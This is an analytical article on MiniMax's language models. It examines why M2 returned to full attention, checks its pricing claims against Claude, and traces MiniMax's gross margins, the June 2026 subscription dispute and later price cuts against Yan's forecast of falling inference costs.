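The return to full attention surprised developers. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, says the main reason was quality. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it did clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, or combining several pieces of information to reach an answer. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they could not be sure that the tests would predict the performance of a still larger model, or that the hybrid had no other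 hidden weaknesses.

The second reason was that the software for linear attention was immature. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs spend much of their running time on memory access. They are also more sensitive to rounding, which makes it harder to store their running totals compactly, and they need new methods for drafting tokens and for caching. Caching greatly affects an agent's costs because the agent sends much of the same conversation back to the model at every step. Sun thought all these problems were solvable.

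MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2. With texts of 32,000 tokens, the windowed version and full attention both scored 99.0 on two retrieval tests. At 128,000 tokens, the windowed version's score on one of them fell to 72.0, compared with 90.0 for full attention. After further training, it did worse on several programming and agent tests but better on some others, including a simulation of retail customer service.

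The engineers had added the windows to a model that had already learned with full attention, so the experiment tested neither lightning attention nor a model trained with windows from the start. Sun says that later training can hardly change the attention patterns a model forms early on. The results support MiniMax's choice for M2 more strongly than they support a general conclusion against attention methods that use less compute.

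M2 pays for this choice on long texts. A rough estimate of the arithmetic for each new token is:

2 × parameters used + 4 × earlier tokens × heads × head width × standard-attention layers

Text-01 has 64 heads and ten standard layers, while M2 has 48 heads and 62 layers. If M2's heads are also 128 numbers wide, the estimates are:

| Earlier tokens | MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax-M2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92 | 21 |
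| 10,000 | 95 | 35 |
| 60,000 | 111 | 111 |
| 190,000 | 154 | 309 |

*Billions of operations per new token.*

M2 needs much less computation than its predecessor for short conversations, about the same at 60,000 tokens and twice as much near its limit of roughly 190,000. It also stores keys and values for 62 layers instead of ten. Agents often work with long texts, so MiniMax gave up some of the savings where M2's customers could most use them. VentureBeat reported that in 2026 MiniMax's M3 moved to sparse attention, which also needs less computation than full attention.

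### Is M2 really 8% of the price of Claude?

MiniMax priced M2 at $0.30 (2.1 yuan) per million input tokens and $1.20 (8.4 yuan) per million output tokens. It described this as 8% of the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic that cost $3 and $15. The claim is right for output, but for input the figure is 10%, as Claw Times also noted. For a job with one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens:

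M2: $0.30 + 0.2 × $1.20 = $0.54

Claude Sonnet 4.5: $3.00 + 0.2 × $15.00 = $6.00

M2's price is 9% of Claude's. Caixin Global (2025) reported the claimed figure as 8% of Claude's "cost", which is true only if "cost" means the price customers pay.

Which model M2 is compared with matters more than the difference between 8% and 10%. Willison pointed out that M2's price was similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, smaller models from Google and OpenAI. M2 is a bargain only if it performs more like Sonnet than like them. In MiniMax's own tests, M2 came close to the best foreign models at using tools and searching for information, but was slightly behind them at programming.

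M2 was also more expensive than MiniMax's own Text-01. In yuan, the input price more than doubled and the output price rose by 5%. Long agent conversations may explain some of the increase, but MiniMax may also have kept part of its savings as margin or sold Text-01 close to cost.

### The price of a finished task

Customers want finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they use to produce it and how often they succeed. A customer who retries until the result is right pays, on average, the price of one attempt divided by the success rate, as with the error rates Yan gave in 2024.

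Suppose Sonnet completes the job above in 75% of attempts, while M2 uses twice as many tokens per attempt and succeeds in 50%. A finished job then costs $8.00 with Sonnet and $2.16 with M2, or 27% as much instead of 9%. These rates are invented, but they show how much M2's cost advantage can shrink. With equal success rates, M2 would have to use 11 times as many tokens to cost as much as Sonnet.

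M2 reasons between steps, which adds to its token use. MiniMax's head of engineering, Skyler Miao, also told developers to send all of M2's earlier reasoning back with each request, Willison reported. If M2 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 20 steps, the customer pays 2.4 cents for 20,000 output tokens and, without caching, another 5.7 cents for 190,000 input tokens of repeated reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 also reasons between steps, so this doesn't necessarily put M2 at a disadvantage to it.

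At launch, M2 ranked first among models with freely downloadable parameters on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. MiniMax said it ranked in the top five of all models on the index, which then combined ten tests. But the ranking doesn't show how many tokens M2 needed to earn its score, and an average over ten tests is a poor guide to how often M2 will succeed at a particular customer's work.

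### The free period

MiniMax let developers try M2 for free over the weekend before its launch on 27 October, then extended the free API trial until 7 November. It also offered its M2-powered agent for free "until our servers can't keep up". Fortune (2025) reported that M1 had also been free through the API at its launch.

These offers were subsidies, although M2's API offer was short and had an announced end. They are somewhat inconsistent with Yan's criticism of companies that spend heavily to attract users. They also make early use of M2 poor evidence for his argument, since developers who try a free model may not pay for it later.

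The list price is a better test of whether MiniMax can compete without subsidy. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · 每美元性能* estimates that the hardware cost of running later models in the series on Nvidia's GB200 is $0.06 per million tokens at 68 tokens a second per user, $0.16 at 105 and $0.48 at 143. M2 ran at about 100 tokens a second at launch, so its list price would leave a comfortable margin on such hardware.

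But the estimate is for short requests and for newer chips than MiniMax may have had in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's R1 cost about seven times more to run on the older H100. If the same factor applied to M2, a million tokens would cost about $1.15, almost as much as MiniMax charged for output and far more than it charged for input.

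## Do MiniMax's prices and accounts since M2 bear out the argument?

If MiniMax's low prices come from technical gains, its API sales should earn a positive gross margin, and it should be able to sustain those prices without new money from investors. The API sales probably do earn a positive gross margin, though a much smaller one in 2026 than before M2. MiniMax has not yet shown that it can sustain the prices without new investment.

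MiniMax could lose money overall without subsidising its prices. According to its draft listing document, it counts the cost of running models for customers as cost of sales and the cost of training them as research and development. Only the cost of running them matters for subsidy as defined here. A company can earn 70 cents of gross profit on every dollar of API revenue and still lose money because it is training the next model. But research is hardly optional, because the company would soon lose its customers if it stopped training new models.

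### Revenue and gross margin

MiniMax lost $1.87 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of this, $1.59 billion was an accounting loss on preferred shares, which the company had to treat as debt and which rose in value as its listing approached. Without that and two smaller items, the loss was $250.9 million, almost exactly what MiniMax spent on research.

| Period | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Research and development |
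|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 30.4 | 3.7 | 12.1% | 124.3 |
| Second half of 2025 | 48.6 | 16.4 | 33.7% | 128.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 116.6 | 20.8 | 17.9% | 296.9 |

*Millions of dollars. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full year's minus the first half's.*

In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), MiniMax compares the latest margin with the 12.1% of a year earlier and attributes the increase to better infrastructure efficiency. Huang (2026), in *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？*, compares it with the second half of 2025 and finds that the margin nearly halved. Both comparisons are correct, but Huang's is more informative about pricing since M2, which came out in late October 2025. By the same subtraction, the margin was 38% in the third quarter of 2025 and 30% in the fourth.

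Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue rose by $68.0 million and gross profit by $4.4 million, or only about 6.5 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

### What does the API business earn?

According to the listing document, API and enterprise services had a gross margin of 75.1% in 2023, 63.2% in 2024 and 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax's consumer apps, such as the companion chatbot Talkie and the video generator Hailuo AI, had a gross margin of 4.7% in those nine months. The API and enterprise margin is the best evidence in the accounts for Yan's argument, because MiniMax was selling API access at low prices and making a good margin. However, the figure also covers speech and video models, dedicated services and licences, so the margin on text tokens may have been different.

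MiniMax has not given margins by business line in its results since then. The totals still limit what the API margin can be:

API margin = (total gross profit − app margin × app revenue) ÷ API revenue

In the first half of 2026, API and enterprise services brought in $73.9 million, or 63.4% of revenue, and the apps brought in $42.6 million. If the apps' margin was still 4.7%, the API margin was about 25%. The apps' margin was probably higher by then. If the API margin stayed at 69.4% through the first nine months of 2025, the apps must have gone from a loss in the first half of that year to a margin of about 27% in the third quarter. If the apps also had a 27% margin in the first half of 2026, the API margin was about 13%.

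The API business would have sold at a loss overall only if the apps had a gross margin above 49%. That seems unlikely, so the API business probably did not sell at a loss. But a margin of 13–25% is far below 69.4%. If both businesses had kept their earlier margins, the shift towards the API would have raised the company's gross margin to about 46%.

An average can also hide customers served at a loss. Huang blames the fall on the token plan, a subscription that gives developers an allowance of model use. He describes it as low-priced and much less profitable than MiniMax's earlier API sales to businesses. He gives no margin for the plan, but its old terms, described below, make it plausible that some subscribers were served at a loss.

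### An outside estimate of the cost

SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — B200 vs MI300X Performance per Dollar* estimates the hardware cost of running M2's successors, which are the same size as M2, on two more chips. On Nvidia's B200, a million tokens cost $0.04 at 31 tokens a second per user and $0.10 at 67. On AMD's older MI300X, they cost $0.17 and $0.25.

The estimates count input and output together, for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At M2's list prices, the average revenue from such requests is:

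(8 × $0.30 + 1 × $1.20) ÷ 9 = $0.40 per million tokens

This leaves a margin of 75–90% on the B200 and 38–58% on the MI300X. But SemiAnalysis assumes chip costs of $1.73 and $0.95 an hour, which apply to a very large company that owns its chips. MiniMax has mostly rented computing from cloud providers. If it paid twice as much per hour, its margin on the B200 would still be at least 50%, but it would lose money on the MI300X at the higher speed.

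The much lower margin in the accounts could come from older or idle chips, from discounts, from the heavier M3 model released in June, or from subscriptions that sell tokens far below list price.

### From M2.5 to M3

MiniMax released M2.5 in February 2026 and advertised its hourly cost. According to the annual report, running it continuously at 100 output tokens a second costs one dollar an hour. An hour's output at that speed is 360,000 tokens, which would have cost $0.43 at M2's list price, before any charge for input, so the hourly figure isn't evidence of a price cut. MiniMax also claims in the report that $10,000 would pay for four agents for a year. At a dollar an hour each, they would cost about $35,000, so this claim presumably refers to a slower and cheaper version.

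M3 followed on 1 June and was technically more efficient. Its sparse attention divides the stored keys and values into blocks, uses a quick first pass to choose which blocks matter for each query, and does the full attention calculation only on those. The software goes through the blocks one at a time and gathers all the queries that need each block, so the chip reads each block from memory only once. MiniMax reported at launch that, with a million tokens of text, M3 needs a twentieth of the previous model's computation per token and generates text more than 15 times as fast. The saving is much smaller for short texts.

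M3 was nevertheless more expensive than M2 at first. Yicai's *腾讯云：下调MiniMax-M3与Hy-MT2-Pro模型价格* (2026) reported that Tencent Cloud, which resells the model, would halve all its M3 prices from 15 June. Around the same time, according to TMTPost, the bank JPMorgan wanted to see whether customers would stay after a 50% discount ended. But the price apparently never went back up. For requests of under 512,000 tokens, input cost 2.1 yuan per million tokens in both mid-June and October. MiniMax therefore probably launched M3 at list prices of 4.2 yuan for input and 16.8 for output, twice M2's, and cut them to M2's level almost immediately.

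Competition explains this better than engineering does, since inference cost is unlikely to have halved in two weeks. Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026) lists three price cuts in the ten days before M3's launch. DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% on 22 May, Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max at half price on 26 May, and Xiaomi cut prices by up to 99% a day later. Even at 2.1 yuan, M3's input price was about twice that of DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, and its output price was about four times that of V4-Flash.

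### The June 2026 dispute

On the day of M3's launch, MiniMax also changed its subscription for developers. The original Coding Plan gave subscribers a fixed number of model calls per five-hour period, with no weekly limit. The cheapest plan cost 29 yuan a month, when many rivals charged 40–50. In March, MiniMax renamed it the Token Plan and added video, images, speech and music, but still counted calls. On 1 June, without telling subscribers in advance, it began to count tokens, added a weekly limit and raised the price of the cheapest plan from 29 to 49 yuan.

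Many users found that their allowance ran out much faster. One Plus subscriber went from about 1,500 calls in five hours to 300–500. Some users demanded refunds through a consumer complaints site, and MiniMax's shares fell 15.7% that day. In the evening, the company apologised for not explaining the change beforehand and for mishandling existing subscribers' weekly limits.

MiniMax compensated subscribers according to when they had joined. Those who had subscribed before 22 March kept unlimited weekly calls to M2.7 and M3. Those who bought a Token Plan between then and the morning of 5 June got a permanent 50% increase in their weekly M3 allowance. All subscribers got double the usual five-hour allowance for the first week. TMTPost reported that new customers complained of being treated worse than old ones.

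The change made commercial sense because a fixed price per call bears little relation to inference cost, especially for agents. A call might use anywhere from a few hundred tokens to several hundred thousand.

One user had been getting 3–5 billion tokens a month for 49 yuan on the old plan and calculated that the same use would now cost about 175 yuan, 257% more, according to another TMTPost article. Even at SemiAnalysis's lowest estimate of $0.04 per million tokens, processing 3 billion tokens would cost $120, while the user paid about $7. The real cost was probably much lower, because most of an agent's input comes from the cache, but MiniMax very likely still lost money on this customer and had to make up the difference from lighter users or its investors.

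This is the clearest sign of subsidy in MiniMax's pricing, although it comes from the subscription and not the API's list price. The company corrected it by charging more, though Yan says AI companies shouldn't have to rely on that for their profits. The new terms were still generous, since 175 yuan for 3 billion tokens would work out to about 0.06 yuan per million, a seventh of M3's reduced list price for cached input.

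### M3.1 Flash

MiniMax released M3.1 Flash on 19 October 2026 and said the model cut the overall cost of use by 70%. Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) lists its prices as 1 yuan for input, 4 for output and 0.1 for cached input, for requests of any length. M3 cost 2.1, 8.4 and 0.42 yuan for requests under 512,000 tokens, and twice as much for longer ones.

For shorter requests, the list prices of input and output fell by only 52%. But the price of cached input fell by 76%, and agents use a great deal of it. Suppose an agent processes 10 million input tokens, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 100,000:

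| | Tokens | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.5 million | 1.05 | 0.50 | 52% |
| Cached input | 9.5 million | 3.99 | 0.95 | 76% |
| Output | 0.1 million | 0.84 | 0.40 | 52% |
| Total | | 5.88 | 1.85 | 69% |

*Cost in yuan, at the prices for requests of under 512,000 tokens. The token counts are illustrative.*

The 70% claim is therefore credible for agent tasks, and TMTPost reports that MiniMax made the claim about those tasks. A customer who rarely uses the cache saves about 52%, unless the new model also needs fewer tokens or the requests are very long.

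Part of the price cut probably reflects lower costs. According to Yicai, Yan said on the August results call that M3.1 should cost about a third as much to run as M3 had at launch. He said MiniMax would pass the saving on to attract more users, and that he still expected the gross margin to improve. After the release, MiniMax said M3.1 Flash ran nearly three times as fast as its predecessor.

But cutting costs to one third doesn't fully offset cutting prices to 30%. Suppose an M3 task brought in 1 yuan and cost 0.80 to run, a margin of 20%. The same task on M3.1 Flash would bring in 0.30 yuan and cost 0.27, a margin of 11%. MiniMax would have to sell six times as many tasks to earn the same gross profit. The margin will improve, as Yan expects, only if costs fall further than his target.

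They may already have done so. Huxiu's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026) reported in August that MiniMax had tripled its text models' throughput per unit of computing power in just over two months. If that gain applies to M3, the model had nearly reached the target before its successor came out.

### Can volume make up for a thin margin?

Critics think MiniMax has little to offer besides price. Fan (2026), in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*, cites a ranking by Artificial Analysis in which M3 came 17th. M3 cost $0.51 per task on the firm's tests, compared with $0.67 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about $2 for the leading models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, and $3.26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fan argues that computing costs don't fall just because a company lowers its prices, and that a lasting advantage has to come from a model's ability. TMTPost adds that developers can easily replace MiniMax with another provider,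 so the June dispute may have lost it customers as well as goodwill.

Yan replies that price cuts don't conflict with better margins. As long as each token earns some gross profit, he said in August, more use raises total gross profit. That is true if use grows faster than profit per token falls. MiniMax's customers used 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January. But gross profit in the first half of 2026 was only $4.4 million higher than in the previous six months, while research spending rose by $168 million.

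The size of the margin therefore matters as much as whether it is positive. In August, Yan put annual recurring revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a year, at over $800 million. At the company's latest gross margin of 17.9%, this would yield about $143 million in gross profit, a quarter of MiniMax's current annual research spending. The API's old margin of 69.4% would yield $555 million, nearly enough to cover that spending. The $800 million figure is also generous. Huang notes that MiniMax multiplies one week's revenue by 52, while other companies usually annualise a month's, so a single good week can inflate it.

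For now, investors pay for the research. MiniMax met its cash needs in the first half mainly by raising money, and in July it raised about $2 billion more from new shares and convertible bonds. Together with the $1.3 billion it held at the end of June, this would cover more than five years of losses at the first half's rate. MiniMax can keep its prices low for a long time even if sales at those prices don't cover its research.

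Yan doesn't seem to be in a hurry to make MiniMax profitable. Asked in China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* when the company would become profitable, he said the main issue for the industry was still how to develop faster.

### Zhipu's higher prices

Zhipu, by contrast, raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin. By August its annual recurring revenue was $1.6 billion, twice MiniMax's, as TMTPost's *智谱MiniMax，疯狂卖Token* reported. Zhipu said its inference cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year, helped by large-scale use of Chinese chips.

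If these figures are right, Zhipu did at least as well as MiniMax at lowering its costs, and it kept more of the savings. Its models also ranked higher, so customers had a reason to pay more. Zhipu's example counts against the idea that a company has to pass its savings on to grow. It doesn't refute Yan's claim that efficiency is a "moat", since efficiency helped Zhipu too.

Xiaomi's experience better supports Yan's argument. Daily use of its MiMo-V2.5-Pro on the model marketplace OpenRouter rose by 111% after the price cut. But if the price fell by close to 99%, doubling the number of tokens sold would recover only a small part of the lost revenue. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on large models, had warned companies in April against entering blind price wars before they had sustainable businesses.

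### Has the tenfold forecast held?

Yan said in July 2025 that inference cost for leading models could fall tenfold within a year or two. MiniMax's best text model was then M1, at $0.40 for input and $2.20 for output. M3.1 Flash costs about $0.15 and $0.59, so over 15 months the input price fell by a factor of 2.7 and the output price by a factor of 3.7. At a steady rate, a tenfold fall over two years would have cut prices by a factor of 4.2 in that time, and a tenfold fall over one year by a factor of 18. Judged by list prices, the one-year forecast failed and the two-year forecast is slightly behind schedule.

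List prices are a poor guide to cost, however, because the margin also changes:

inference cost = price × (1 − gross margin)

M3's price apparently halved within two weeks, though its cost can hardly have changed much in that time. Zhipu's price rose while its cost fell. MiniMax's gross margin dropped from 33.7% to 17.9%, so its costs rose from 66% of revenue to 82%. If the average price of its services had halved over that period, their average cost would have fallen by only 38%.

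The companies' own cost figures seem to support Yan more. Zhipu's 80% reduction is a fivefold fall in about eight months, which would exceed tenfold in a year if it continued. MiniMax's target for M3.1 was a threefold fall in under five months. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to store keys and values. A tenfold fall by July 2027 is therefore quite possible for models of a given ability.

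But Yan's forecast was about leading models, which have become larger and, in the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3, more expensive. The best Chinese models now cost about four times as much per task as M3. For customers who want the best model available, prices have not fallen anything like tenfold since July 2025.
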